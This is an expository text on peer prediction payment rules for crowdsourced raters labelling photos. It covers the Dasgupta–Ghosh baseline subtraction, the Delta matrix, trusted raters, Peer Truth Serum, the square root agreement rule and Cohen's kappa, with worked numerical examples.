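Raters could also coordinate on the order of the photos. If both see the same list and say "clean" to the first half and "offensive" to the second, they match on every shared photo but on only about half of the pairs of different photos, so they earn about 0.50 without looking at the photos. If the requester shuffles the list separately for each rater, the raters match on only about half of the shared photos too, and earn 0 on average. Shnayder and colleagues prove that, after such a shuffle, a rater who uses different strategies for different positions in the list earns the same on average as one who uses a mixture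 of those strategies on every photo, so they can analyse the rule as if each rater had a single strategy.

Shuffling doesn't help if a rater's report on one photo depends on what the rater saw in others. Someone who has just labelled ten clean photos might call the next one "offensive" because it seems about time for one. Zhang and Schoenebeck point out in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies* (2023) that earlier guarantees for rules of this kind exclude such behavior. Faltings thinks that using the same strategy on every task may be realistic for sensors and other automated sources, but not for people writing reviews. Theorists still rely on this assumption, and Aznag and colleagues adopt it as part of the standard setting in 2026.

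The rule is easier to defend when the raters are programs. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, use it to pay computers that jointly train a model without sharing their data. In one version, each number inside the model is a task, and each computer uses its own data to report whether that number should be raised or lowered. The requester then chooses the bonus and penalty tasks at random from these reports.

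Another way to stop raters from treating bonus and penalty tasks differently is to use A's report on the shared photo for both the bonus and the penalty. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) describe the *d* = 1 rule in this form in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*. A gains 1 if the report matches B's report on the same photo and loses 1 if it matches B's report on a photo that A didn't label. A then needs to label only one photo and has no separate penalty report to manipulate.

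### Setting the scale and avoiding negative pay

The more lopsided the photos are, the larger the scale (the fixed multiplier in step 6) has to be. The figures below assume that raters are right 80% of the time and that the effort of looking at a photo costs them the equivalent of 1 cent.

| Share of photos that are clean | Honest pay per photo before scaling | Scale needed to cover the effort |
|---|---|---|
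| 60% | 0.173 | 5.8 cents |
| 90% | 0.065 | 15.4 cents |
| 95% | 0.034 | 29.2 cents |
| 99% | 0.007 | $1.40 |

As the share of clean photos approaches 100%, the pay for honest answers before scaling approaches zero, so no fixed scale is large enough for every possible share. But Dasgupta and Ghosh note that a requester can choose a scale that works up to some limit, such as 95%, if they know the share can't exceed it.

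Honest raters sometimes lose money on a photo, and few people would accept that from an employer. The baseline is never more than 1, so adding 1 to every score before scaling keeps all payments at zero or above. This doesn't affect incentives, because raters receive the extra 1 whatever they report, but it can be expensive. With 90% of photos clean and a scale of 15.4 cents, honest raters would receive about 16.4 cents per photo for 1 cent's worth of effort, and raters who always said "clean" would receive 15.4 cents.

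A requester may not know how much effort the work takes. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest running trials with increasing pay to see when raters start making the effort. Liu and Chen (2016), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, adjust the scale over many rounds. Each rater receives a fixed amount per task plus the scaled score, and the requester estimates the raters' accuracy from how often their answers match. If everyone is right with probability *p*, two raters match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so a match rate of 68% implies an accuracy of 80%. This estimate is valid only if the raters are honest, because raters who always said "clean" would match every time and appear perfectly accurate.

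Workers who expect to return for later rounds also have a reason to make less effort now, because doing so can mislead the requester into thinking that good work requires higher pay. Liu and Chen therefore randomly split the workers into two groups to weaken the link between what workers report now and the pay they are offered later.

### Simpler penalties that don't work as well

To discourage constant reports, Dasgupta and Ghosh also considered rewarding raters when the overall share of "clean" reports is close to the known base rate of 90%. But raters could earn this reward without looking at any photos by randomly reporting "clean" 90% of the time. Honest raters who are 80% accurate say "clean" on only 74% of photos, so the reward would also encourage them to call some photos "clean" after seeing "offensive".

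Another approach was to reward variety in the reports. Raters could earn that reward by tossing coins, so the requester would still have to pay for agreement. Dasgupta and Ghosh found it hard to balance the two rewards so that honest reporting is both an equilibrium and the highest-paying one.

In the photo example, suppose the requester adds a bonus of *w* × *f*(1 − *f*) to plain agreement pay, where *f* is now the share of all photos that the rater calls "clean". The bonus is zero for a constant report and largest for an even split. When 90% of photos are clean, honest raters earn 0.68 + 0.19*w* and raters who always say "clean" earn 1, so honesty pays more only if *w* is above about 1.66. But no such *w* keeps raters honest, because above about 1.18 a rater whose reference rater is honest can earn more by calling some photos "offensive" after seeing "clean", just to add variety.

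Subtracting the baseline also rewards variety, but it avoids this conflict because the baseline depends on both raters' reports. If both raters change their share of "clean" reports together, the effect on their pay is the same as with *w* = 2, which is enough to make honesty pay more than a constant report. If only one rater makes a small change, the effect on that rater's pay is half as large, as with *w* = 1, which is too little to make false variety worthwhile.

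## Why honest effort earns most once the baseline is subtracted

Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, honest raters in the photo example earn about 0.065 per photo, while raters who always say "clean" or toss coins earn nothing on average. Raters have many other strategies, such as looking at every photo but reporting only some of the offensive ones, or one rater being honest while the other swaps the labels. None of these combinations pays more than honesty from both raters, and one small table is enough to prove it.

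### The Delta matrix

The table compares how often two raters see a given pair of signals on the same photo and on different photos. Shnayder and colleagues call it the *Delta matrix*. If *i* is A's signal and *j* is B's, the entry for that pair is

Δ(*i*, *j*) = Pr(A sees *i* and B sees *j* on the same photo) − Pr(A sees *i*) × Pr(B sees *j*).

When 90% of photos are clean, both raters see "clean" on 58% of the photos they share. When each rater looks at a different photo, both see "clean" with probability 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.5476. The entry for the pair ("clean", "clean") is the difference, 0.0324.

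| | B sees "clean" | B sees "offensive" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A sees "clean"** | 0.5800 − 0.5476 = 0.0324 | 0.1600 − 0.1924 = −0.0324 | 0 |
| **A sees "offensive"** | 0.1600 − 0.1924 = −0.0324 | 0.1000 − 0.0676 = 0.0324 | 0 |
| **Total** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row and column sums to zero. In the top row, the joint probabilities add up to 0.74, because A sees "clean" 74% of the time overall. The products also add up to 0.74, so the differences sum to zero. With two labels, this means all four entries are the same size, with alternating signs.

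### Why no other strategy pays more

Suppose each rater uses one strategy for all photos. After a given pair of signals, their reports are then equally likely to match whether the signals came from the same photo or from different ones. Only the frequency of the pair differs, and the Delta matrix records that difference. The average pay is therefore the sum, over all four pairs of signals, of

Δ(*i*, *j*) × (the chance that the reports match after signals *i* and *j*).

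If neither strategy involves chance, the reports either always match after a given pair or never do, so the pay is the sum of the entries where they match. Honest raters match in the top left and bottom right cells, so they earn 0.0324 + 0.0324 = 0.0648. Those two entries are positive and the other two are negative, so no other selection of cells has a larger sum. A strategy that involves chance earns an average of what strategies without chance earn, so it can't do better. Shnayder and colleagues published this argument as a simpler alternative to the original proof.

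By the same sum, if one rater ignores the photos, the average pay is zero whatever the other rater does. If A ignores them, the chance of a match depends only on what B saw, so both entries in a column get the same weight and cancel out. For example, if A always says "clean" and B is honest, their reports match in both cells of the left column, and 0.0324 − 0.0324 = 0.

### The pay for partly honest strategies

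A little algebra gives the exact pay for every strategy. Let *X* be 1 if A says "clean" and 0 if A says "offensive", and define *Y* in the same way for B. The match score is *XY* + (1 − *X*)(1 − *Y*), which equals 1 − *X* − *Y* + 2*XY*. Writing E for an average, the match score on a shared photo averages 1 − E[*X*] − E[*Y*] + 2E[*XY*]. Reports on different photos are independent, so the baseline averages 1 − E[*X*] − E[*Y*] + 2E[*X*]E[*Y*]. Subtracting leaves

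average pay = 2(E[*XY*] − E[*X*]E[*Y*]).

The expression in brackets is the *covariance* of the two reports, a standard measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. For honest raters, it is 0.58 − 0.5476, the top left entry of the Delta matrix.

Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that every strategy is a mixture of four simple ones: answering honestly, swapping the labels, always saying "clean" and always saying "offensive". Suppose a rater says "clean" 90% of the time after seeing "clean" and 30% of the time after seeing "offensive". The rater could produce the same pattern by answering honestly on a random 60% of photos and, without looking, saying "clean" on another 30% and "offensive" on the remaining 10%.

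The constant parts of a mixture add nothing to the covariance, and a swapped report subtracts as much as an honest one adds. So a rater's strategy affects the average pay only through its honest share minus its swapped share. This difference, here called the rater's *responsiveness*, equals the chance of saying "clean" after seeing "clean" minus the chance of saying "clean" after seeing "offensive". For the rater above, it is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The general formula is

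average pay = honest pay × A's responsiveness × B's responsiveness.

Responsiveness is 1 for an honest rater, −1 for one who swaps the labels, and 0 for an uninformed one. The product of two raters' responsiveness therefore can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if both are honest or both swap. Two raters who use the 90%/30% strategy earn 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.0648, or about 0.023 per photo.

Raters who report their best guess instead of their signal earn nothing in this example, because their best guess is always "clean".

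### What accuracy is worth

Let *P* be the share of clean photos, and let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that A and B see a photo's true label. A sees "clean" with probability *p* on a clean photo and 1 − *p* on an offensive one, a difference of 2*p* − 1. For B, the difference is 2*q* − 1. Since the raters' mistakes are independent, their signals vary together only because the true label varies from photo to photo. The variance of the true label is *P*(1 − *P*), so honest raters earn on average

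2(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)*P*(1 − *P*).

If both raters have accuracy *p*, the pay becomes 2(2*p* − 1)²*P*(1 − *P*). With *p* = 0.8, it is 2 × 0.36 × 0.09 = 0.0648 when 90% of photos are clean, and 2 × 0.36 × 0.24 = 0.1728 when 60% are.

Dasgupta and Ghosh give half this amount in their first proof because they drop a factor of 2 between two lines. They restore it in a later theorem, and the slip doesn't affect their conclusions, but a requester who used the printed formula would set the scale twice as high as necessary.

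In their model, a rater who doesn't look has an accuracy of one half and earns nothing. Looking more carefully raises both accuracy and pay. If 90% of photos are clean and B's accuracy is 80%, A earns 0.0648 with an accuracy of 80% and 0.0864 with an accuracy of 90%. A's pay also depends on B's work. If B's accuracy falls to 60%, A earns only 0.0216 with an accuracy of 80%, for the same effort that earned 0.0648 before.

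A rater gains nothing by looking at only some of the photos. Someone who looks at half of them and tosses a coin for the rest earns half as much as someone who looks at them all, for half the effort. If looking at one photo is worthwhile, looking at all of them is too, unless the work becomes more tiring as the shift goes on.

### The balance condition

The proof so far assumes each rater uses one strategy for all photos. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that honesty remains an equilibrium when raters can choose a different strategy for each photo. This result relies on their requirement that each report count exactly as much in penalties as in bonuses.

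The table shows what A's report on a single photo earns on average when B is honest and 90% of photos are clean. Each figure is the chance that A's report matches B's, minus the expected agreement once for each baseline that includes A's report.

| Baselines in which the report appears | Honest | Always "clean" | Always "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.680 | 0.740 | 0.260 |
| 1 | 0.065 | 0 | 0 |
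| 2 | −0.550 | −0.740 | −0.260 |

Honesty is best only in the middle row, but smaller imbalances can be harmless. When baselines use several reports from each rater, each appearance counts for only a fraction, so a report's total weight may not be a whole number. In the photo example, honesty stays best for any weight between about 0.48 and 1.18. When 99% of photos are clean, that range shrinks to about 0.94 to 1.015. A requester who doesn't know the base rate is safe only with a weight of exactly 1.

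The condition is needed even if all raters are equally accurate, although Dasgupta and Ghosh remark otherwise. Both raters in the table are right 80% of the time, yet a rater who knew that one report would never appear in a baseline would stop looking at that photo. The condition is unnecessary if raters must treat all their photos alike, because reports that count too often then make up for those that count too rarely.

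### The equilibria that remain

The responsiveness formula also shows which equilibria the rule has. A earns most by being honest if B's responsiveness is positive, and by swapping the labels if it is negative. If it is zero, A earns nothing whatever A does, so A has no reason to look at the photos. In equilibrium, then, both raters are honest, both swap the labels, or both ignore the photos. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) find the same three kinds of equilibrium in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*. The scoring rules in the earlier restaurant example had at least seven.

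Honesty is still not a dominant strategy, since an honest rater loses 0.0648 per photo if the reference rater swaps the labels. Shnayder and colleagues call a rule *strongly truthful* if it pays strictly more when everyone reports honestly than under any other combination of strategies, except one in which everyone makes the same swap. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule is strongly truthful when there are two labels and the signals are positively related.

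The exception for swapping is unavoidable. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, prove that if a rule makes honesty an equilibrium without using prior knowledge of the signals, it can't always pay honesty more than relabelling. For example, raters might see "clean" on 74% of photos on one platform and "offensive" on 74% on a second platform that mirrors the first. Honest reports from the first platform then look exactly like swapped reports from the second, and vice versa. A rule that uses only the reports must pay the same for reports that look the same, so it can't pay honesty more than swapping on both platforms.

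Feng and colleagues note that knowing which label is more common is enough to tell the two cases apart, and a moderation platform usually knows this. Raters are also unlikely to swap labels, because they would have to look at every photo and trust each other to misreport, for the same pay as honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh call swapping unnatural and risky.

The equilibrium in which everyone guesses is a more realistic danger. It pays nothing beyond any fixed payment, but it takes no effort, and a rater who starts looking at the photos while everyone else guesses gains nothing. Subtracting the baseline makes this equilibrium less attractive than honesty but gives no single rater a reason to leave it.

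### Adding a few trusted raters

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that guessing stops being an equilibrium if every rater has some chance, however small, of facing a trusted reference rater. A trusted rater looks at the item, reports honestly and is right more than half the time. Examples include a teaching assistant in an online course or a worker with a long record of accurate ratings.

If everyone else except a few trusted raters guesses, a rater who also guesses earns zero on average, even when paired with a trusted rater. A rater who looks at the photo earns zero on average when paired with a guesser but a positive amount when paired with a trusted rater. If 1% of reference raters are trusted, all accurate raters are right 80% of the time, and 90% of photos are clean, looking earns an average of 0.01 × 0.0648 = 0.00065 per photo. The requester doesn't have to know who the trusted raters are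 or pay more for matching them.

Under plain agreement pay, a rater who stops guessing gives up guaranteed matches with the other guessers. Dasgupta and Ghosh state that the requester would have to identify the trusted raters and pay a bonus for matching them, inversely proportional to the chance of being paired with one.

Suppose 60% of photos are clean, 1% of reference raters are trusted, and the rest always say "clean". Compared with always saying "clean", looking at the photos and reporting honestly lowers a rater's chance of matching an ordinary reference rater by 44 percentage points and raises the chance of matching a trusted one by only 12. For an honest rater to earn more, agreement with a trusted rater would have to pay more than 363 times as much as ordinary agreement. If 90% of photos are clean, no multiple is large enough, because a rater who always says "clean" matches a trusted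 rater more often than an honest rater does.

The theorem is weaker than it seems when looking at a photo takes effort. An average gain of 0.00065 justifies that effort only if the scale is large enough, and Dasgupta and Ghosh choose a large enough scale in their proof. If the effort of looking is equivalent to 1 cent, the scale has to exceed $15.43, a hundred times what a rater needs when everyone else is honest. Once the group switched to honest rating, each rater would earn $1 per photo for 1 cent's worth of effort. So payments under this rule also grow in inverse proportion to the chance of meeting a trusted rater. The requester doesn't have to identify the trusted raters, though, and doesn't have to raise pay if looking takes no effort.

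Trusted raters also break the tie between honesty and swapping. If 10% of reference raters are trusted and everyone else swaps the labels, swappers earn 0.0518 per photo instead of 0.0648. If all raters are equally accurate, swapping remains an equilibrium until half of the reference raters are trusted.

### Whether raters would learn to be honest

Feng and colleagues study raters who adjust their strategies as they go. Two raters, A and B, label the same sequence of photos. A gains 1 if A's report on the current photo matches B's report on that photo, and loses 1 if it matches B's report on the previous photo.

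Under this version, a rater who always gives the same answer cannot accumulate a large total. A rater who always says "clean" gains 1 when B switches from "offensive" to "clean" and loses 1 when B switches back. Since these switches alternate, the rater's total stays between −1 and 1 however many photos they label. In the 90% example, an honest rater with an honest partner would earn about 65 after 1,000 photos.

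Feng and colleagues prove that if both raters favour whichever of the four simple strategies would have earned the most so far, they eventually either both report honestly or both swap their reports. The proof requires that the chance of trying other strategies falls quickly enough as the best strategy's lead grows, and that each kind of matching pair of signals is more common than each kind of mismatch. The second condition holds when 60% of photos are clean but not when 90% are, because both raters then see "offensive" on only 10% of photos, while each kind of mismatch occurs on 16%.

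The result also doesn't account for effort. A rater has to look at every photo to know what honesty would have earned, so the model can't explain why someone who never looks would start. Even if looking took no effort, the result wouldn't follow from the weaker assumption that raters have *no regret*, meaning that in the long run they do as well on average as they would have done with the best single strategy. Feng and colleagues show that two raters can satisfy this condition by following a prearranged sequence of constant reports unrelated to the photos.

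### When raters see more than two shades

Raters rarely see a photo as simply "clean" or "offensive". Frongillo and colleagues model a rater's impression as a number on a continuous scale. In their model, the requester asks raters to report one label if the number is above a cut-off and the other if it is below. The researchers ask whether raters would stick to that cut-off.

Suppose impressions follow a bell curve, with half of their variance coming from the photo and half from the rater's own noise. Suppose also that the requester sets the cut-off so that raters call 24% of photos offensive. A rater whose impression is right at the cut-off expects the reference rater to say "offensive" about 34% of the time. That is more than the 24% baseline, so "offensive" pays better even for photos slightly below the cut-off. If raters gradually respond to this incentive, the cut-off falls until they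 call half of all photos offensive.

Raters also drift away from constant reports, which is a benefit. In the same model, plain agreement pay pushes them towards constant reports from any cut-off except the exact middle. But under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule the requester can't choose what the labels mean. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of peer grading, where students would end up marking half of all assignments unsatisfactory. When the researchers skewed the distribution of impressions, the stable cut-off moved towards the longer tail, but the requester still couldn't control it. The two-label honesty guarantee therefore applies best to photos that raters see as clearly one thing or the other.

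### The assumptions about raters and pay

The proof requires the raters' signals to be positively related. Raters only have to see "clean" more often on clean photos than on offensive ones. They don't have to be equally accurate, or equally good at recognising both labels. Suppose they recognise 95% of clean photos but only 30% of offensive ones. They then see "clean" on 70% of offensive photos, which is less than 95%, so honesty still pays, though only about 0.011 per photo when 90% are clean.

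Honest raters lose on average when one of them is worse than chance. If A is right 80% of the time and B only 40%, each loses about 0.022 per photo by answering honestly, and either could gain by reporting the opposite label. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest screening raters on a sample of tasks to exclude those who are worse than chance.

The photos must also be interchangeable, so that raters can't tell before looking which ones are harder or more likely to be offensive.

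Finally, each extra unit of pay must be worth as much to the rater as the last. Zhang and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using the example of a rater who labels two photos. Each photo serves once as the bonus task and once as the penalty task, and the rater's score is the average of the two results. A constant report always scores exactly zero because any gain on one photo is cancelled by an equal loss on the other. With 90% of photos clean and an honest reference rater, an honest rater scores 1 about 11.6% of the time, −1 about 5.1% of the time, and zero otherwise.

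Honest reporting has the higher average score, 0.0648, but unlike the constant report, it can produce a loss. Even if looking takes no effort, a rater who weighs losses more than about 2.3 times as heavily as equal gains will prefer the constant report. Zhang and colleagues mention two common cases where pay isn't proportional to the score: workers who receive bonuses only above a cut-off, and students who care more about their letter grade than their exact mark.

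One solution is to pay with lottery tickets. The requester converts a score between −1 and 1 into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so that −1 gives no chance, zero gives 50% and 1 gives certainty. In the two-photo example, an honest rater wins 53.2% of the time and a rater who always gives the same answer wins 50%. Leaving aside the effort of looking, any rater who wants the prize should therefore report honestly, however much they dislike losing.

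A single lottery makes pay depend mostly on luck. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the photos into groups, holding a lottery for each and averaging the results. The pay still tracks effort less closely than the original score does.

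## Other ways to correct for expected agreement

The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule measures how often two raters agree on different photos and subtracts that rate from their score. Other rules use answer frequencies from a whole population of raters or from the same photos, and several divide by these frequencies instead of subtracting them. These choices affect how many reports a requester needs and how much raters can gain by agreeing without looking at the photos.

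### Frequencies fixed in advance

Suppose a platform knows from past work that honest raters say "clean" on 74% of photos. It could calculate their expected agreement once (0.6152) and subtract that number from every match score. Honest raters would earn 0.6800 − 0.6152 = 0.0648, the same as under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. But two raters who always said "clean" would earn 1 − 0.6152 = 0.3848, almost six times as much.

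Subtracting a fixed amount from agreement pay doesn't change raters' incentives, and neither does replacing the penalty report with a coin toss. Dasgupta and Ghosh's baseline does change them, because it rises with blind agreement.

Fixed frequencies are more useful if the requester applies them to each label separately. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) pays 1/*R*(*x*) for a match on label *x*, where *R*(*x*) is the label's share of all earlier reports. The requester publishes these shares after every round. The rule suits a stream of people who all observe the same thing, such as the air pollution in one place, and needs only two reports per round.

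If the published shares in the photo example are 74% and 26%, a match on "clean" pays 1.35 and a match on "offensive" pays 3.85. A rater who sees "offensive" expects to earn 1.48 by reporting it and 0.83 by reporting "clean". Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium even when 90% of photos are clean, and honest raters earn 1.17 on average. But raters who all report "offensive" earn 3.85 each. Updating the published shares reduces this reward only slowly. If the shares are based on 1,000 honest reports, raters could submit about 4,100 blind reports of "offensive" before a match paid less than honest rating did.

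The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, obtains the frequencies by also asking people to predict how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Kong (2021), in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*, objects that the method requires an infinite number of participants and that making the predictions takes extra effort.

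### Dividing by how common the label is

Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, take the frequencies from the current batch of reports instead. Let *R*(*x*) be the share of label *x* among all reports in the batch, leaving out the report that the requester is scoring. Before scaling, a rater who reports *x* receives

- 1/*R*(*x*) − 1 if the reference rater also reported *x*;
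- −1 if the reference rater reported something else.

If everyone says "clean", *R*("clean") is 1 and each match pays zero. A rater who ignores the photos and says *x* matches with probability *R*(*x*), so the average pay is *R*(*x*) × 1/*R*(*x*) − 1, which is also zero.

When raters are honest and 90% of photos are clean, a match on "clean" pays 0.35 and a match on "offensive" pays 2.85. The table shows a rater's expected payment for each report when the others are honest.

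| | Reports "clean" | Reports "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| **Saw "clean"** | 0.059 | −0.168 |
| **Saw "offensive"** | −0.168 | 0.479 |

Weighted by how often honest raters see each label, their pay averages 0.168, compared with zero for the constant report.

Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule if raters' beliefs meet the *self-predicting condition*. When a rater sees a label, the probability they assign to the reference rater having seen the same label must rise by a larger factor than the probability they assign to any other label. In the photo example, a rater who sees "offensive" raises the probability that the reference rater saw "offensive" from 26% to 38%, a factor of 1.48. The probability of "clean" falls from 74% to 62%, a factor of 0.83. The condition holds even though "clean" is still more likely. Faltings and colleagues give the example of a customer who dislikes a highly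 rated product and suspects they received a bad one. The customer may still think most buyers are satisfied, but should think dissatisfaction is a little more common than they did before.

With two labels, the condition holds whenever the raters' signals are positively related. It can fail with more labels when some are easily confused.

Dividing by frequency also gives raters a stronger reason to look when most of the others are lazy. Suppose 10% of the other raters are honest and the rest always say "clean". Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, a rater who looks and reports honestly earns a tenth of the usual amount, or 0.0065 per photo. With division by frequency in a large batch, the same rater earns 0.128 per photo. Only honest raters say "offensive", so the label is rare and a match on it pays about 37. But the rater gets such a match on only one photo in 100, which makes the income erratic.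 If the lazy raters instead answer at random, saying "clean" 90% of the time, the honest rater's average falls to 0.032.

### Why division needs many reports

A small sample gives the right baseline on average, so a rule that subtracts it creates the right incentives at any sample size. *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2015) points out that dividing by the baseline does not guarantee this, because the average of 1/*R* is not 1 divided by the average of *R*.

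Suppose the requester estimates *R* from four honest reports on other photos, and pays nothing for a match on a label that none of the four contains. The average payment for a match on "offensive" should be 1/0.26 = 3.85, but it is only 2.20, mostly because 30% of samples of four reports contain no "offensive" report. For "clean", the average is 1.51 instead of 1.35. A rater who sees "offensive" then expects to earn 0.85 by reporting it and 0.93 by reporting "clean", so honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

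Radanovic and colleagues correct this in a more robust version of their rule. They draw one report from each photo in a sample and include the reference rater's report on the shared photo, so a match never involves dividing by zero. A rater whose label is absent from the sample receives zero. A sample of only two reports has four possible results.

| Reference rater's report on the shared photo | Report on another photo | *R* | Pay |
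|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 1 | 0 |
| Matches | Differs | 1/2 | 1 |
| Differs | Matches | 1/2 | −1 |
| Differs | Differs | 0 | 0 |

These are the payments of the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule with one penalty report, so subtraction is equivalent to division with the smallest sample. In the photo example, the pay for honest reports rises from 0.065 with two reports to 0.160 with ten, and approaches 0.168 as the sample grows.

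With two labels, honesty remains the best-paid equilibrium in this version for any sample size, as long as payments are scaled up enough to cover the raters' effort. With more labels, the sample must be larger if raters tend to confuse some labels or rarely use them. Each rater can label just one photo, but the requester then needs many raters to supply the rest of the sample. Shnayder and colleagues add that the requester would still need them even if it knew the true frequencies, because the incentives depend on payments changing when the reports change.

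### The square root rule

In *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms*, Kamble and colleagues also divide the payment for a match, but they use a different frequency. For each label, they find the share of photos on which two other raters both gave that label. A match on the label pays 1 divided by the square root of this share, and a mismatch pays nothing.

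In the photo example, honest raters' shares are 0.58 for "clean" and 0.10 for "offensive", with square roots of 0.762 and 0.316. A match on "clean" therefore pays 1/0.762 = 1.31, and a match on "offensive" pays 1/0.316 = 3.16. Honest raters earn 0.58 × 1.31 + 0.10 × 3.16 = 1.078 on average. Raters who all give the same constant report earn 1, as do raters who each toss a coin with the same bias.

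Without the square root, raters would earn as much by tossing coins as by answering honestly. For honest raters, a match on "clean" would pay 1/0.58 and occur 58% of the time, which contributes 1 to the average payment. A match on "offensive" would contribute another 1, so they would earn 2 on average. Raters who tossed coins would also earn 2, because each label would again contribute 1.

The square root also makes honesty an equilibrium. A rater who sees "offensive" does best to report it if

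Pr(one sees "clean", the other "offensive") < √(Pr(both see "clean") × Pr(both see "offensive")).

In the photo example, this is 0.16 < √(0.58 × 0.10) = 0.24. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees the same relation for every pair of labels, however many labels there are, as long as the raters are interchangeable and no two labels carry the same information. The rule therefore works without the self-predicting condition. It requires many photos and at least three raters per photo, but each rater can label just one photo.

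Kamble and colleagues conjectured and later proved that, with enough photos, no equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays noticeably more than honesty. The proof doesn't cover groups whose members use different strategies.

Raters are not always interchangeable. Suppose a viewer who loves action films enjoys a film, and a viewer who loves dramas dislikes it. Both may conclude that it is an action film and expect the same opinions from other viewers. If a payment rule uses only the reports and makes "good" the best report for the first viewer, it also makes "good" the best report for the second. Kamble and colleagues conclude that a rule needs information beyond the reports to make honesty strictly best for both.

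For mixed groups with two labels, they assume that raters may differ in strictness but that each is more likely to call a worse photo "offensive". They divide by the label's overall frequency, almost exactly as Radanovic and colleagues do. For small numbers of photos, they offer a rule that pays 1 for matching a rater on the same photo and another 1 for differing from a rater on a different photo. This equals the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment plus 1.

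### Kappa and related statistics

Researchers who classify texts or diagnose patients have long needed to know whether two people agree more than chance would explain. William Scott proposed a statistic called pi for this purpose in 1955, and Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960. Both have the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa divides the excess over expected agreement by the largest value that excess could take, so perfect agreement scores 1 and agreement at the expected rate scores 0. For honest raters in the photo example, kappa is 0.0648/0.3848 = 0.168.

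Dividing by the label's frequency also pays honest raters 0.168. The two numbers are equal because both are the correlation coefficient of the reports when there are two labels and both raters use each label at the same rate. In that case, the coefficient is the covariance of the reports divided by their variance, or 0.0324/(0.74 × 0.26).

Cohen's kappa computes expected agreement from each rater's own frequencies, as Dasgupta and Ghosh do, but takes those frequencies from the photos that both raters labelled. Scott's pi pools the two raters' frequencies first. If A always says "clean" and B is honest, kappa is 0, but pi is −0.149 because it also counts the difference between their frequencies as disagreement. Pi makes sense for a researcher who wants to know whether one coder could replace another. In a payment rule, it would give raters a reason to imitate each other's frequencies.

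Like pi, Krippendorff's alpha pools the frequencies, but it adds a correction for small samples. If the reports on 100 photos occurred in exactly the expected proportions, pi would be 0.168 and alpha 0.173. Alpha also allows for missing reports and more than two raters, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others.

The next table compares the main methods for large samples and raters who are 80% accurate. It shows how much more raters earn or score by reporting honestly than by tossing coins.

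| Method | Source of the frequencies | Correction | 90% clean | 60% clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | The two raters, on different photos | Subtract | 0.065 | 0.173 |
| Radanovic and colleagues | All other raters in the batch | Divide | 0.168 | 0.351 |
| Kamble and colleagues | Pairs of other raters, on the same photo | Divide by the square root | 0.078 | 0.162 |
| Cohen's kappa | The two raters, on their shared photos | Subtract, then divide | 0.168 | 0.351 |

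### The prevalence objection

The last row shows a common complaint about kappa. At both base rates, the raters are equally accurate and match on 68% of photos, yet kappa falls from 0.351 to 0.168 when clean photos become more common. The effect can be much larger. If raters are 95% accurate and 99% of photos are clean, they match on 90.5% of photos, but their kappa is only 0.14. Critics argue that such a low score misrepresents good raters.

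Defenders of kappa can reply that a high match rate means little when nearly every photo is clean. In the 99% example, when one rater says "offensive", the other agrees less than 20% of the time. Most of their "offensive" reports are mistakes about clean photos, so the reports are weak evidence of which photos are offensive. Both sides have a point, because kappa describes a set of reports on a particular pile of photos but is a poor way to compare the skill of raters who worked on different piles.

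One proposed remedy sets expected agreement to one half, whatever the raters report. The adjusted score is then twice the match rate minus 1, which is 0.36 at both base rates. This makes the raters easier to compare, but it would be a very bad payment rule, because raters who always said "clean" would score 1, the maximum.

### Paying raters by kappa

Unlike a statistic computed from existing reports, a payment rule changes what people choose to report. Kappa is undefined for the behavior the requester most wants to prevent. If both raters always say "clean", observed and expected agreement are both 1, and kappa is 0/0. A researcher can leave the result blank, but a requester must decide what to pay. Paying 1 because the raters never disagreed would again reward constant answers, so the requester should pay zero. Honest raters would sometimes receive zero too, because both say "clean" to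 every photo in a batch of four 11% of the time.

Kappa also rewards partial effort too generously. Suppose B is honest, and A looks at half the photos and says "clean" to the rest. Kappa falls from 0.168 to 0.100, so A keeps 60% of the pay for half the effort, because A's extra "clean" reports also shrink the denominator. To make looking at every photo worthwhile, the scale must be about 8.8 times the cost of looking at one photo. The rule of Radanovic and colleagues needs a scale of only 5.9 times that cost, because one rater's reports barely affect the frequencies in a large batch.

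Kappa and division by frequency can both give high scores for agreement on a rare answer. Suppose all raters can recognise one photo in a batch of 100, and they call it "offensive" and everything else "clean" without looking further. Kappa is then 1, its maximum, and the rule of Radanovic and colleagues also pays an average of 1 per photo, while the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule pays about 0.02. Subtraction alone is therefore safer when raters might all recognise even one photo.

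### Measuring the departure from independence

Kong and Schoenebeck explain why different corrections can all reward honesty. They compare the joint distribution of two raters' reports with the distribution that would result if the reports were independent but had the same frequencies. A measure of the distance between the two is a form of *mutual information*, the amount that one rater's report reveals about the other's. One large family of such measures has the form

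sum over all pairs of reports of joint probability × *f*(product of separate probabilities / joint probability),

where *f* is a convex function with *f*(1) = 0. If the reports are independent, every ratio is 1 and the measure is zero.

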